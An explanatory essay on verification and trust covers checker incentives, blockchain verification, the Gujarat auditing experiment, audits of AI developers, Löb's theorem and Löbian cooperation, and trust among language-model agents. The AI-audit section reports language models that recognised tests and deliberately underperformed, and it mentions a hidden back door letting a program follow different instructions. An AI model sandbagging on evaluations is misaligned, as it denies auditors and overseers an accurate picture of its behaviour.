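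Free riding wipes out everything the towns could have saved by sharing a checker. Each town is equally well off whether it checks or not, so its average cost is c, the cost of a check. Together the 50 towns still lose £400,000 on average, mostly from failed bridges but partly from duplicate checks. A shared checker would have cost them £20,000.

Real towns that talk to one another can do better than this by splitting the cost, or by making one town responsible and telling the others. A large town with several bridges at stake might also pay for a check whatever the others do. The result applies best to strangers who can't easily make agreements, such as the anonymous members of a computer network.

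### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchains, which are shared records of transactions that no single organisation controls, have a version of this problem. In Bitcoin, and in Ethereum under its original rules, computers called *miners* race to add the next block of transactions, and the winner earns a reward. The other miners are supposed to verify the new block before they build on it, but Ethereum did not pay them for doing so, as Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues point out in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier’s Dilemma* (2020).

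Luu, Teutsch, Kulkarni and Saxena described the resulting *verifier's dilemma* in 2015. A miner who verifies a block falls behind in the race for the next one, but skipping the check risks building on an invalid block, which the rest of the network will reject along with everything added to it. Miners may be willing to verify a block if it takes almost no time, but they have a strong reason to skip the check if the block contains a long computation. The race makes this temptation stronger than it is for the towns, because a miner who checks also helps its competitors.

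Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, blame the verifier's dilemma for a split on 4 July 2015 that temporarily disrupted the Bitcoin network. They conclude that a blockchain can be relied on to check only small computations correctly.

A checker who is paid for each check can collect the fee without looking, and a larger fee gives her no more reason to look. Paying her only for the errors she finds gives her a reason, but only if she expects to find enough of them to cover her costs. If a check costs her £1 and each error earns her £100, checking is worthwhile only when more than 1% of answers are wrong. If authors become honest enough to bring the share of wrong answers below 1%, checkers stop looking and authors can start cheating again. A bounty can therefore limit cheating but not eliminate it.

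*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) proposes letting miners challenge transactions, rewarding them for finding errors and penalizing them for false alarms. The penalties discourage miners from challenging everything, but a miner who almost never finds an error still has little reason to search.

### Deliberate errors as a reward for attention

Truebit, the system that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for running long computations on Ethereum, gets round this by supplying errors for checkers to find. The planted errors described earlier measured a checker's skill, while these give her a reason to use it. It works as follows:

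1. Someone posts a task and pays a fee for the work, plus a tax that goes into a jackpot fund.
2. A lottery picks a *solver*, who prepares a correct answer and a wrong one. The solver commits to both by publishing their hashes.
3. About once in every 1,000 tasks, at random, the system makes the solver put forward the wrong answer. The random draw combines a secret number that the solver has already committed to with data from the next block, so nobody can predict it.
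4. Checkers decide whether to challenge the answer. They don't find out whether the system forced an error until they have decided.
5. A checker who challenges a forced error wins a jackpot, and the solver then reveals the correct answer. If the error wasn't forced, the two go through much the same narrowing-down procedure as in refereed delegation, and the loser forfeits its deposit.

Since only one task in 1,000 has a forced error, the jackpot has to be worth at least 1,000 times the cost of a check. The average payment per check is no more than a fair fee, but a checker earns it only by checking. Teutsch and Reitwießner think checkers may want more, because most checks will earn them nothing. They estimate that the tax would have to be between 500% and 5,000% of the cost of the task, so a £1 computation would cost between £6 and £51 in total.

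Refereed delegation needs at least one honest server. Teutsch and Reitwießner reject that assumption for a public network because they doubt that anyone would keep checking strangers' work for nothing. Their system, Truebit, relies on self-interest instead, so someone can also attack it by making checking unprofitable.

If several checkers report the same forced error, each one's jackpot halves with every additional report. This stops a checker from collecting more by reporting under several names. But an attacker who finds a forced error can report it under 100 names, leaving almost nothing for anybody. If he does this often enough, the honest checkers will leave, and he can submit a false answer that nobody checks.

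Teutsch and Reitwießner reply that checkers should choose tasks at random, so that an attacker can't know which ones they will skip. If each task gets five honest checkers on average, the chance that a particular task gets none is about 0.7%. An attacker would then gain on average only if a false answer was worth more than about 150 times the deposit he would lose. Truebit can't rule that out, because it can't measure what a false answer is worth to someone outside the system.

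A licensing board could use the same method with bridge checkers. If one calculation in ten contained a deliberate error and each check cost £8,000, the board would have to pay at least £80,000 for each error found. It would also have to withdraw every altered calculation before anybody built from it. Truebit can withdraw its deliberate errors automatically because the solver has already committed to the correct answer.

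### The Gujarat experiment

Checkers have a different reason to neglect their work when the people they check choose and pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a 1996 court order required highly polluting factories to hire an auditor every year. The auditors visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the state's pollution control board. By 2009 the board, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

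The rules already included safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. An audit team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. This suggests auditors often didn't take all the readings.

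Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For two years, the new system worked like this:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
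- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of a proper audit and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these *back-checks* could happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

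Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system without warning the auditors. They could then compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and other particles in the air, while 59% of the back-checks were over the limit. The auditors put 73% of factories just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but only 19% of the back-checks were in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

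The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. In the terms used for bridge checkers, the auditors' detection rate rose from about 35% to 86%. The share of readings reported as legal that were wrong fell from about a third to about 8%. These rough figures are worked out from the group averages and assume that auditors never reported a violation where there wasn't one.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at the factories under the new one. Better firms volunteering for the experiment therefore can't explain the improvement. The comparison also shows that the auditors could do the job when they had reason to.

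Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the highest readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

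The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which the board was most likely to punish. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. More accurate checks changed factories' behaviour only where somebody was likely to act on the results.

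The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because random assignment, central payment, higher fees and back-checks all started together. The research team didn't have enough factories to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with back-checks. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and go on inventing readings.

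The bonus for accuracy began a year later, which provides some separate evidence about its effect. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. There was no such jump under the old system. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, though they describe these figures as far from definitive. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors still reported 39% of factories as just below the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

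### Audits of AI developers

Customers and governments can rarely inspect an AI developer's work themselves, so they have to rely on someone who can. Proposals for arranging this in 2026 include Illinois's Senate Bill 315, California's auditor registry and outside evaluators who work inside the companies. The Gujarat experiment suggests asking who chooses the auditor, who pays, what the auditor can see and who rechecks the findings.

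A law such as Senate Bill 315 can require developers to accept audits, but 13 years of a similar requirement hadn't made audits of Gujarat's factories reliable. An audit law is much stronger if the developer can't pick or dismiss its auditor. A public body could assign the auditor and pay it a fixed fee from a levy on all developers. Developers would still bear the cost, but none could use the payment to influence a report. The levy would also prevent free riding among the customers, insurers and governments that rely on the same audit.

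A registry limits whom a developer can hire, and it may keep out people who lack the skill. But Gujarat's auditors were certified and still filed false reports, so registration is not enough if developers can choose the most lenient auditor on the list. A registry would be more useful if it published how often rechecks had confirmed each auditor's findings, but these records would grow slowly because there are few large AI developers. An auditor whose findings were confirmed in all ten rechecks could still be wrong up to about 26% of the time, at 95% confidence.

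Embedded evaluators have the best chance of seeing what a developer actually does. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to take in outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI pledged the same. The Hugging Face break-in shows why such access matters. An auditor who read only OpenAI's written procedures could easily have missed that the company wasn't running its monitoring software on the tests involved. An evaluator with access to the test records could have noticed this before the attack.

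But these commitments are voluntary, and a company that chooses, pays and can dismiss its evaluators has the same power over them that Gujarat's factories had over their auditors. Working inside the company may also make evaluators less critical. Duflo and colleagues cite research in which Bazerman and others argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Assigning evaluators at random for a fixed term would help with both problems. The term should probably be longer than a year, since a new evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work.

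An AI audit is in one way easier to recheck than a factory's pollution audit, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model the auditor tested, while pollution changes from day to day. A second team could then repeat a random sample of the tests without telling the auditor which ones. This would give more outsiders access to valuable secrets, and it would only show whether the auditor had reported the results correctly. If the tests were inadequate, the second team would miss the same problems.

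The tests are the hardest part, because there is no agreed measure of whether an AI model is safe, whereas Gujarat had legal limits and standard ways of measuring compliance. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) points out that work is easiest to delegate to an untrusted party when the result is easy to verify, as with a mathematical proof. Open-ended work requires either a trusted party or expensive supervision, and a safety audit is much closer to open-ended work than to a proof.

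Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models recognised that they were being tested and deliberately underperformed. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their factory visits in advance, so a factory could similarly switch on its pollution controls just for the day. Unannounced visits solve that problem for factories, but a model may recognise a test from its contents. Auditors of models therefore also need records of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

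One reason to rely on such audits is that outsiders have few other ways to learn what happens inside a developer. Another is that Gujarat's auditors became much more accurate when their incentives changed. However, AI auditors have few developers with whom to build a track record, no settled standard to apply and, in many arrangements, a client who can replace them. On balance, a favourable report deserves substantial weight only if someone other than the developer chose the auditor and a second team rechecked some of the findings. An unfavourable report deserves weight even without these safeguards, because an auditor who depends on the developer has little reason to invent a problem.

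## Whether formal reasoners can accept each other's proofs

A safety audit is hard to rely on partly because nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI model is safe. Mathematical proof doesn't have that problem. Suppose A and B are programs that reason from the same axioms by the same rules, so they agree exactly on what counts as a proof. B proves a statement P, and A learns this from a record it has no reason to doubt, but doesn't see the proof. Even then, A generally can't prove that it is safe to add P to the things it knows.

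To get from "B has proved P" to P itself, A needs the principle "if P is provable, then P". Logicians write □P for "P is provable in this system", so the principle becomes

□P → P

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that a formal system can establish the principle "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. Anyone who adopts the system's axioms presumably accepts the principle for every statement, since they think that whatever follows from the axioms is true.

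### Löb's theorem

The theorem covers any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a system proves □P → P, then it also proves P. The proof needs three facts about these systems:

- If the system proves X, it also proves □X.
- The system proves that if "X → Y" and X are both provable, then Y is provable.
- The system proves that if X is provable, then □X is provable too.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians can build in arithmetic much as Thompson built a program that prints its own source code. Let S be the sentence "If S is provable, then P". Now suppose that the system proves □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

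1. If S is provable, then "if S is provable, then P" is provable, because that is what S means.
2. If S is provable, then "S is provable" is also provable, by the third fact.
3. Putting these together with the second fact, if S is provable, then P is provable.
4. If P is provable, then P, by the supposition. So if S is provable, then P.
5. The last sentence is S itself, so the system has now proved S.
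6. Since S is provable, step 4 gives P.

This holds for any statement P, including "0 = 1". A system that proved "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent system can't prove even this one case of the principle. Because 0 = 1 is false, this case amounts to the claim that the system never proves 0 = 1, which means that the system is consistent. Kurt Gödel had already shown in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

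A's designers might try adding the principle to the axioms for every P. If the principle refers to provability in the enlarged system, Löb's theorem applies to that system too, so the system proves everything, including 0 = 1. If it refers only to provability in the old system, A can accept B's results as long as B uses only the old axioms, but A can't accept results from another program that uses A's new axioms. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system can't trust itself on a question unless it can already prove the answer.

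The theorem limits only what A can prove. If the axioms are true, so is P, and a person who is confident of the axioms can sensibly believe P on B's word, but A can't because it accepts only what it can derive.

If B sends the proof itself, A can check it line by line, as the proof kernels described earlier do, down to the last line, P. A has then proved P and needs no principle about what is provable. A doesn't have to find a proof but still has to check all of it.

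A can also prove the principle for proofs up to a fixed length. For example, A can prove "if P has a proof of up to 1,000 characters, then P" by checking every string of up to that length. If one of them is a proof of P, A has proved P, and the statement follows. If none is, the statement is true because its condition is false. An alphabet of 100 characters gives more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings to check, so A would do far better to ask B for the proof.

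### The tiling agents problem

Asking for the proof doesn't help if B hasn't written it yet. Imagine a program that operates a lifting bridge and moves the deck only after proving that the move will hurt nobody. An engineer offers to replace it with a faster program that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule. The old program must first prove that installing the new one will hurt nobody. It can't check the new program's moves one at a time, because there will be thousands of them in conditions that nobody can foresee. It has to argue in general:

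1. The new program will make a move only if it has proved that the move is safe.
2. Whatever the new program proves is true.
3. Therefore every move it makes will be safe.

Löb's theorem rules out the second step, so the old program would have to reject a replacement that reasons exactly as well as it does, even an exact copy of itself. It also couldn't prove that its own future actions will be safe.

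Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle* in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They studied AI systems that rewrite themselves, and called agents *tiling* if they will approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but said these only partly addressed the underlying puzzles.

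### Trusting weaker systems

A program can approve a replacement that reasons from weaker axioms. If level 0 is ordinary arithmetic, level 1 adds the principle that whatever level 0 proves is true, level 2 adds the same principle about level 1, and so on. A program at level 10 can approve a replacement at level 9, which can approve one at level 8. The tenth replacement is at level 0 and can't approve even a successor that reasons in ordinary arithmetic.

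A and B can use a version of this for a single proof. ZFC, the standard axiom system for set theory, has infinitely many axioms, but any one proof uses only finitely many. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of its axioms. For any particular P, it can also prove that if P follows from those axioms, then P. So if B reports which axioms it used, A can accept P without seeing the proof. But ZFC can't prove this for all finite sets at once, so a replacement program would have to use a list of axioms fixed in advance.

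The decline can be stopped. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) reports that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two constructions of an endless sequence of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a level of deductive power set at the start. In a related result, Soares (2014) shows in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* that some proof-based agents can tile if they can prove that their environment has certain convenient properties.

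*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* proposes a smaller permission instead, under which the second agent may only think and the first still performs every action. Accepting the second agent's judgement that one particular action is justified is easier than authorising it to act, and the paper already has a way to handle this easier problem. The new bridge program would recommend moves and the old one would carry them out. However, the old program would have to stay in charge permanently, which defeats the purpose if the engineer wanted to retire it.

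Another response is to give up one of the facts that Löb's proof relies on. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose knowledge is true and who have strong evidence for their beliefs, but who don't always know whether they know something, as often seems true of people. Löb's theorem can't be derived in the paper's logic. This approach doesn't help A and B, because a system that includes ordinary arithmetic can always prove that it has proved something.

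### Trust in degrees

An agent that reasons with probabilities can avoid the obstacle without giving up any of its axioms. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). A can be 99.9% confident that its system is consistent, and hence that "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", without having to believe that 0 = 1.

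A gives up certainty, and small doubts accumulate with each replacement. If each of 100 successive replacements has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsound, there is about a 90% chance that all of them are sound. For most purposes, this is still better than using a proof-based agent that can't approve a copy of itself.

But ordinary probability theory isn't enough for an agent that reasons about proofs, because it assumes the agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such an agent would never need to hear from B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The method treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

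A logical inductor comes to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, for a statement P and a probability t,

Pr_now(P | Pr_later(P) ≥ t) ≥ t

So if the inductor learned only that it would think P at least 90% likely after another year of computing, it would think P at least that likely right away. This condition has the same form as total trust in an expert, with the inductor's later self as the expert.

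The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly, because a sharp threshold would cause trouble with a statement meaning "my later probability for this statement will be below 50%". If the later probability turned out to be 50% or more, the statement would be false, so an inductor that learned this should reject the statement.

Logical induction supports self-trust but has other limitations. The self-trust theorem holds in the long run, with no guarantee of how soon, and Demski and colleagues point out that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. The theorem concerns an inductor's own later beliefs, so A can apply it to B only if A has some other reason to think that B believes what A itself would come to believe.

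### Trust as leaving another agent alone

Demski and colleagues define trust this way: agent A trusts agent B if A, given the opportunity, wouldn't prefer to modify B. The definition depends on which modifications are available, since an engineer might be happy with a program's axioms but want to change its alarm sound. It applies to people as well as programs. A person who trusts an AI system in this sense wouldn't want it built differently, and a system that trusts people wouldn't want to interfere when they try to change it or shut it down.

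Many agents don't trust even their later selves. Suppose a perfect predictor of your behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, you get $100, but only if the predictor foresees that you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses you $10, so an agent that follows the usual theories of rational choice would refuse. Before the toss, that agent would therefore want to rewrite itself so that it would pay.

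Demski and colleagues study agents that use *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit itself to beforehand. In the simplest version, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. If its outcomes depend only on how it behaves and not on how it thinks, it can never do better by modifying itself, because an unmodified agent could follow a plan that produces the same behaviour. This result has little bearing on trust, because the agent has already worked out everything its later self will do and doesn't need to trust it. It therefore falls short of Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's earlier *Vingean principle*, which requires a theory of trust to allow for agents that can't predict each other's actions.

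A more realistic agent makes each choice as it arises, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, it chooses twice between pressing a red button and a green one, and at the second choice it doesn't remember the first. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability g to its other choice being green, the expected payoff is 10g dollars for green and 5(1 − g) dollars for red. It will press red whenever g is below a third, and would have done better to fix both choices in advance.

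Demski and colleagues prove that if such problems don't arise and a few other conditions hold, an agent that makes each choice separately never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent doesn't need to know what it will do later, only that it will use the same decision rule. In outline, the agent expects its later self's choice to be at least as good as any action it could force that self to take.

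The last part of this argument is the weak one, because it requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how strong your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they admit that it nearly breaks the Vingean principle. The theorem also limits each modification to changing the response to a single observation, so it doesn't cover an agent that can rewrite itself wholesale. The theorem is best read as a list of what an agent would have to believe to trust its successor, and one of those beliefs already contains most of the conclusion.

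These weaknesses come from treating the agent as if it could model itself completely. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that it can't, because the agent is part of the world it reasons about and its model of that world has to fit inside a piece of it. Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops the separate class of self-modifying actions, whose effects were assumed to be certain, and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's later computation. In January 2026 he called this an incremental improvement, and he hoped to work towards a theory of agents whose concepts change as they learn during the rest of the year. Such a theory would matter for the bridge, because a replacement program might follow exactly the same rule but differ in what it counts as hurting somebody.

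### Cooperation between programs that read each other

The theorem that stops A from accepting B's proofs can also help them cooperate. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, both get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 point if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who meet only once tend to defect and get 1 point each.

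The players in a game can also be programs that read each other's source code before choosing. Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of such programs a *program equilibrium* if neither programmer could do better by submitting a different one. He showed that a program can cooperate safely by doing so only with an exact copy of itself. That test is fragile, since one extra space in a program's code is enough to make the other program defect.

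Mihaly Barasz and colleagues replaced the comparison with a proof in 2014. Suppose Ann and Ben write programs separately, perhaps in different languages, and each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. This looks circular, since each program seems to be waiting for the other. But let P be "both programs cooperate":

1. Suppose P is provable. Then it is provable that Ben's program cooperates, so Ann's program finds a proof of this and cooperates. For the same reason, Ben's program cooperates too.
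2. So if P is provable, then P. Both programs can work this out from the source code.
3. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

In the earlier cases, the principle "if P is provable, then P" was true only because the axioms were reliable, which the system can't prove. Here Ann and Ben have written programs that make P true if it is provable, so the principle is easy to prove for this one statement.

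Barasz and colleagues assumed that the programs could search for proofs forever. Andrew Critch removed that assumption in 2019 with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. He used it to show that the programs still cooperate if the limit on their search is high enough.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked around 100 computer science graduate students and academics what two such programs would do. After discussing it in small groups for about five minutes, roughly 95% guessed that the searches would find no proof and the programs would defect. The self-referring sentence in Löb's proof avoids the endless regress that most people imagine the proof has to follow, in which Ann's program proves that Ben's program proves that Ann's program proves something, and so on.

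### The generous program that defects

Critch and colleagues also studied a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, whereas the cautious programs above defect unless they can prove that their opponent will cooperate. Two programs of this new kind defect against each other, even though their rule seems more favourable to cooperation. Let P be "both programs defect". If P is provable, each program finds a proof that the other will defect, and so defects itself. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so both programs defect.

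The table shows what happens when the programs can search long enough.

| Programs | Outcome | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and cautious | Both cooperate | 2 and 2 |
| Generous and generous | Both defect | 1 and 1 |
| Cautious and one that always cooperates | Both cooperate | 2 and 2 |
| Cautious and one that always defects | Both defect | 1 and 1 |
| Generous and one that always defects | Both defect | 1 and 1 |
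| Cautious and generous | Unknown | Perhaps 3 and 0 |

The search limit can change what a generous program does. If the program checks only proofs of up to ten characters, it will cooperate with a program that always defects, because even proving that the other program defects takes more than ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, it would find the proof and defect.

Nobody has proved what happens when a cautious program meets a generous one. Critch and colleagues conjecture that neither program finds the proof it is searching for, so the cautious program defects and the generous one cooperates. Proving this would require showing that a search runs out without giving the other program enough information to prove the same thing.

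### Why the cautious program rewards legibility

A cautious program never cooperates with an opponent that defects, provided its proof checker is sound. A bug like those in Lean's kernel could break this guarantee. The program also fails to cooperate with some opponents that would have cooperated, because it can't find the proof within its limit. An author whose code would cooperate gets 2 points against a cautious program if the code is easy to verify, but 0 if it is too tangled to verify within the limit.

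Critch and colleagues point out a second effect. Roughly, a cautious program cooperates with any opponent that always cooperates with legible cooperators, so it rewards other programs both for being legible and for rewarding legibility. The researchers suggest that a few cautious programs might change a whole population this way, but leave open the question of when this would happen. The builder who pays engineers only for calculations his checker can follow similarly influences how they write.

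This incentive has a gap because a cautious program also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everybody, even defectors. Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues designed a variant, PrudentBot, that runs a second proof search and defects against such programs. This could drive them out of a population and leave defectors with nobody to exploit. PrudentBot requires unlimited computing power, and in 2022 Critch and colleagues listed a version with limited computing power as an open problem.

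### Payor's lemma and larger groups

The proof for two programs extends to a group. A result named after James Payor, *Payor's lemma*, gives a simpler route to the same outcome. For any statement E,

if the system proves □(□E → E) → E, then it proves E

The proof has three steps:

1. If E is true, then "if E is provable, then E" is trivially true as well. So if E is provable, □E → E is provable.
2. By the condition of the lemma, E follows if □E → E is provable. Together with step 1, this means that if E is provable, then E. The system has now proved □E → E.
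3. Because the system has proved □E → E, the condition of the lemma gives E.

Let E be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates", and suppose each member cooperates if it can prove □E → E, meaning that if there is a proof that everyone cooperates, then everyone does. If □E → E is provable, every member cooperates, so E is true. This implication satisfies the lemma's condition, so everyone cooperates.

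If one member always defects, E is provably false. The statement □E → E then amounts to a claim that the system is consistent, which the system can't prove, so the other members defect too. This protects them, but it also means that one defector among a hundred programs would end cooperation among the other 99, unless they had arranged to leave it out of the group.

For systems that include ordinary arithmetic, the new test gives the same answer as proving outright that everyone cooperates, because Löb's theorem turns a proof of □E → E into a proof of E. But the proof of Payor's lemma uses neither a self-referential sentence nor the third fact in Löb's proof, so the lemma might still hold for reasoners that don't always know what they have proved. Demski hopes the lemma will make this kind of cooperation more robust.

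### How far the results reach beyond formal proof

Critch and colleagues think that similar results may hold for agents that don't write formal proofs. Their argument needs agents that can express facts about numbers and computations, derive beliefs from other beliefs, and represent those derivations and the resources they use as objects to reason about. A reasoner that lacked one of these abilities would become more powerful by gaining it, so they expect very general reasoners to have all three.

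They also show that the agents needn't be certain of one another. In a probabilistic version, each program searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%. The result still depends on a formal proof, though one about probabilities.

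A trained neural network, such as a language model, is a harder case. Another program can read all of its billions of parameters, but nobody knows how to turn them into a short proof that the network will cooperate, so a cautious program would defect against it. Even when a proof can be found, it may be about the wrong program, because a back door like Thompson's would let an opponent publish one set of instructions and follow another.

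Even a proof of cooperation between two simple programs may take too long to find. The cautious program tries every string in alphabetical order, so the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If its programmer puts the proof of Löbian cooperation at the top of the list, the search ends at once. In practice, the two programmers would therefore need to agree on some standards beforehand. Caspar Oesterheld has proposed that the programs simulate each other instead, which he argues takes less computation.

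Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could use the same idea. Two companies that will each cooperate once they know the other will could inspect each other's rules, culture and staff, then sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement comes true because both companies believe it, even though it isn't a contract and nobody can enforce it. Critch and colleagues also warn that institutions that cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other could turn against each other when they become more open, as the two generous programs do.

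This part of their argument is more of an analogy than a result. Löb's theorem determines what two proof-searching programs do, because they must act on any proof they find. Two companies in the same position could consistently expect cooperation and cooperate, or expect defection and defect, and no theorem forces them to cooperate. Economists face the same ambiguity with currency crises, where investors' fears can cause the collapse they fear. Krugman doubted how often this had happened in the 1990s, because such a crisis is hard to distinguish from one that was coming anyway.

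The obstacle to accepting another agent's proofs also matters less outside formal logic. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a reasoner that estimates quantities from heuristic arguments, which it may later revise. If this reasoner found an argument that a good argument for P exists, it could raise its estimate for P without finding that good argument itself. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to prevent this, but the idea is untested because nobody has yet built such a reasoner.

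People and most software rely on one another without the principle that Löb's theorem rules out. A builder can act on his checker's error rate without proving that the checker is never wrong, as long as the evidence for that rate comes from outside the checker's own reasoning. A checker that shares his axioms and declares them sound gives him no such evidence.

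## How language-model agents check and trust one another

A language-model agent can rely on a teammate without proof that its answers are correct. It can look at how often the teammate has been right and decide whether the next answer is worth checking. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well agents do this. Some agents check so much that they never act, while others accept false claims without checking them.

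### An escape game with paid checks

Yujiao Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how much agents pay to check their teammates' work. Four agents, A, B, C and D, must find a four-part password to escape from a room. Each part is the answer to a simple sum, and each agent knows only its own sum. For the other three, it can see which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round, an agent can do one of three things:

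- pass;
- pay one coin to see another agent's sum and solve it, which either endorses the existing answer or adds a rival one;
- volunteer a password.

If the password is right, every surviving agent escapes. If it is wrong, the volunteer dies. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one survivor at random. Each agent starts with four coins and scores the number it has left if it escapes, or zero if it doesn't.

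The same language model plays A, B and C, while D is a script that gives right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. Nobody tells A, B and C when D is wrong, so they have to infer it from a conflicting answer to D's sum or from the death of a volunteer.

Some models are more cautious than others to begin with, so Chen compared each model with a *memoryless* version of itself, which carried nothing over between games. The ordinary version kept a running summary of earlier games. If it checked less than the memoryless version, Chen counted the difference as trust.

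Chen tested six models. Each played at least 50 memoryless games, five series of games in which D was always right, and ten series of 11 games for each of five patterns of failure. The table shows how many checks A, B and C together made per game, on average.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
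| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

When D was always right, the first four models checked about 60–85% less than their memoryless versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. GPT-5.4 mini made 0.8 fewer checks per game, but it is unclear whether this was more than chance, because Chen reports the fall as statistically significant in the main results but not in the appendix.

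These figures count checks on every teammate, not just D. Since A, B and C also rarely got such easy sums wrong, the fall in checking mostly shows that the models learned to trust a reliable team. Measuring their trust in D in particular requires looking at which teammates they checked.

### How suspicion returned after a failure

A single failure in the first game made GPT-5.1 and Opus trust the team less than they otherwise would have, although they still checked less than their memoryless versions. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much as if it had no memory. Sonnet checked almost exactly as much as it did when D was never wrong, so it is an exception to Chen's general description that checking stayed well above that level.

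GPT-5.1 concentrated on the culprit, D, aiming 47.5% of its checks at D with memory and 7% without. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 3% to 27.5%, only about what D would get if the model checked everyone equally. Opus and Sonnet aimed about a quarter of their checks at D with or without memory, so a single failure didn't lead either model to focus on D.

Failures could also undo existing trust. When D was right for three games and then wrong for two, Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game instead of 1.33, and Sonnet 2.87 instead of 2.20.

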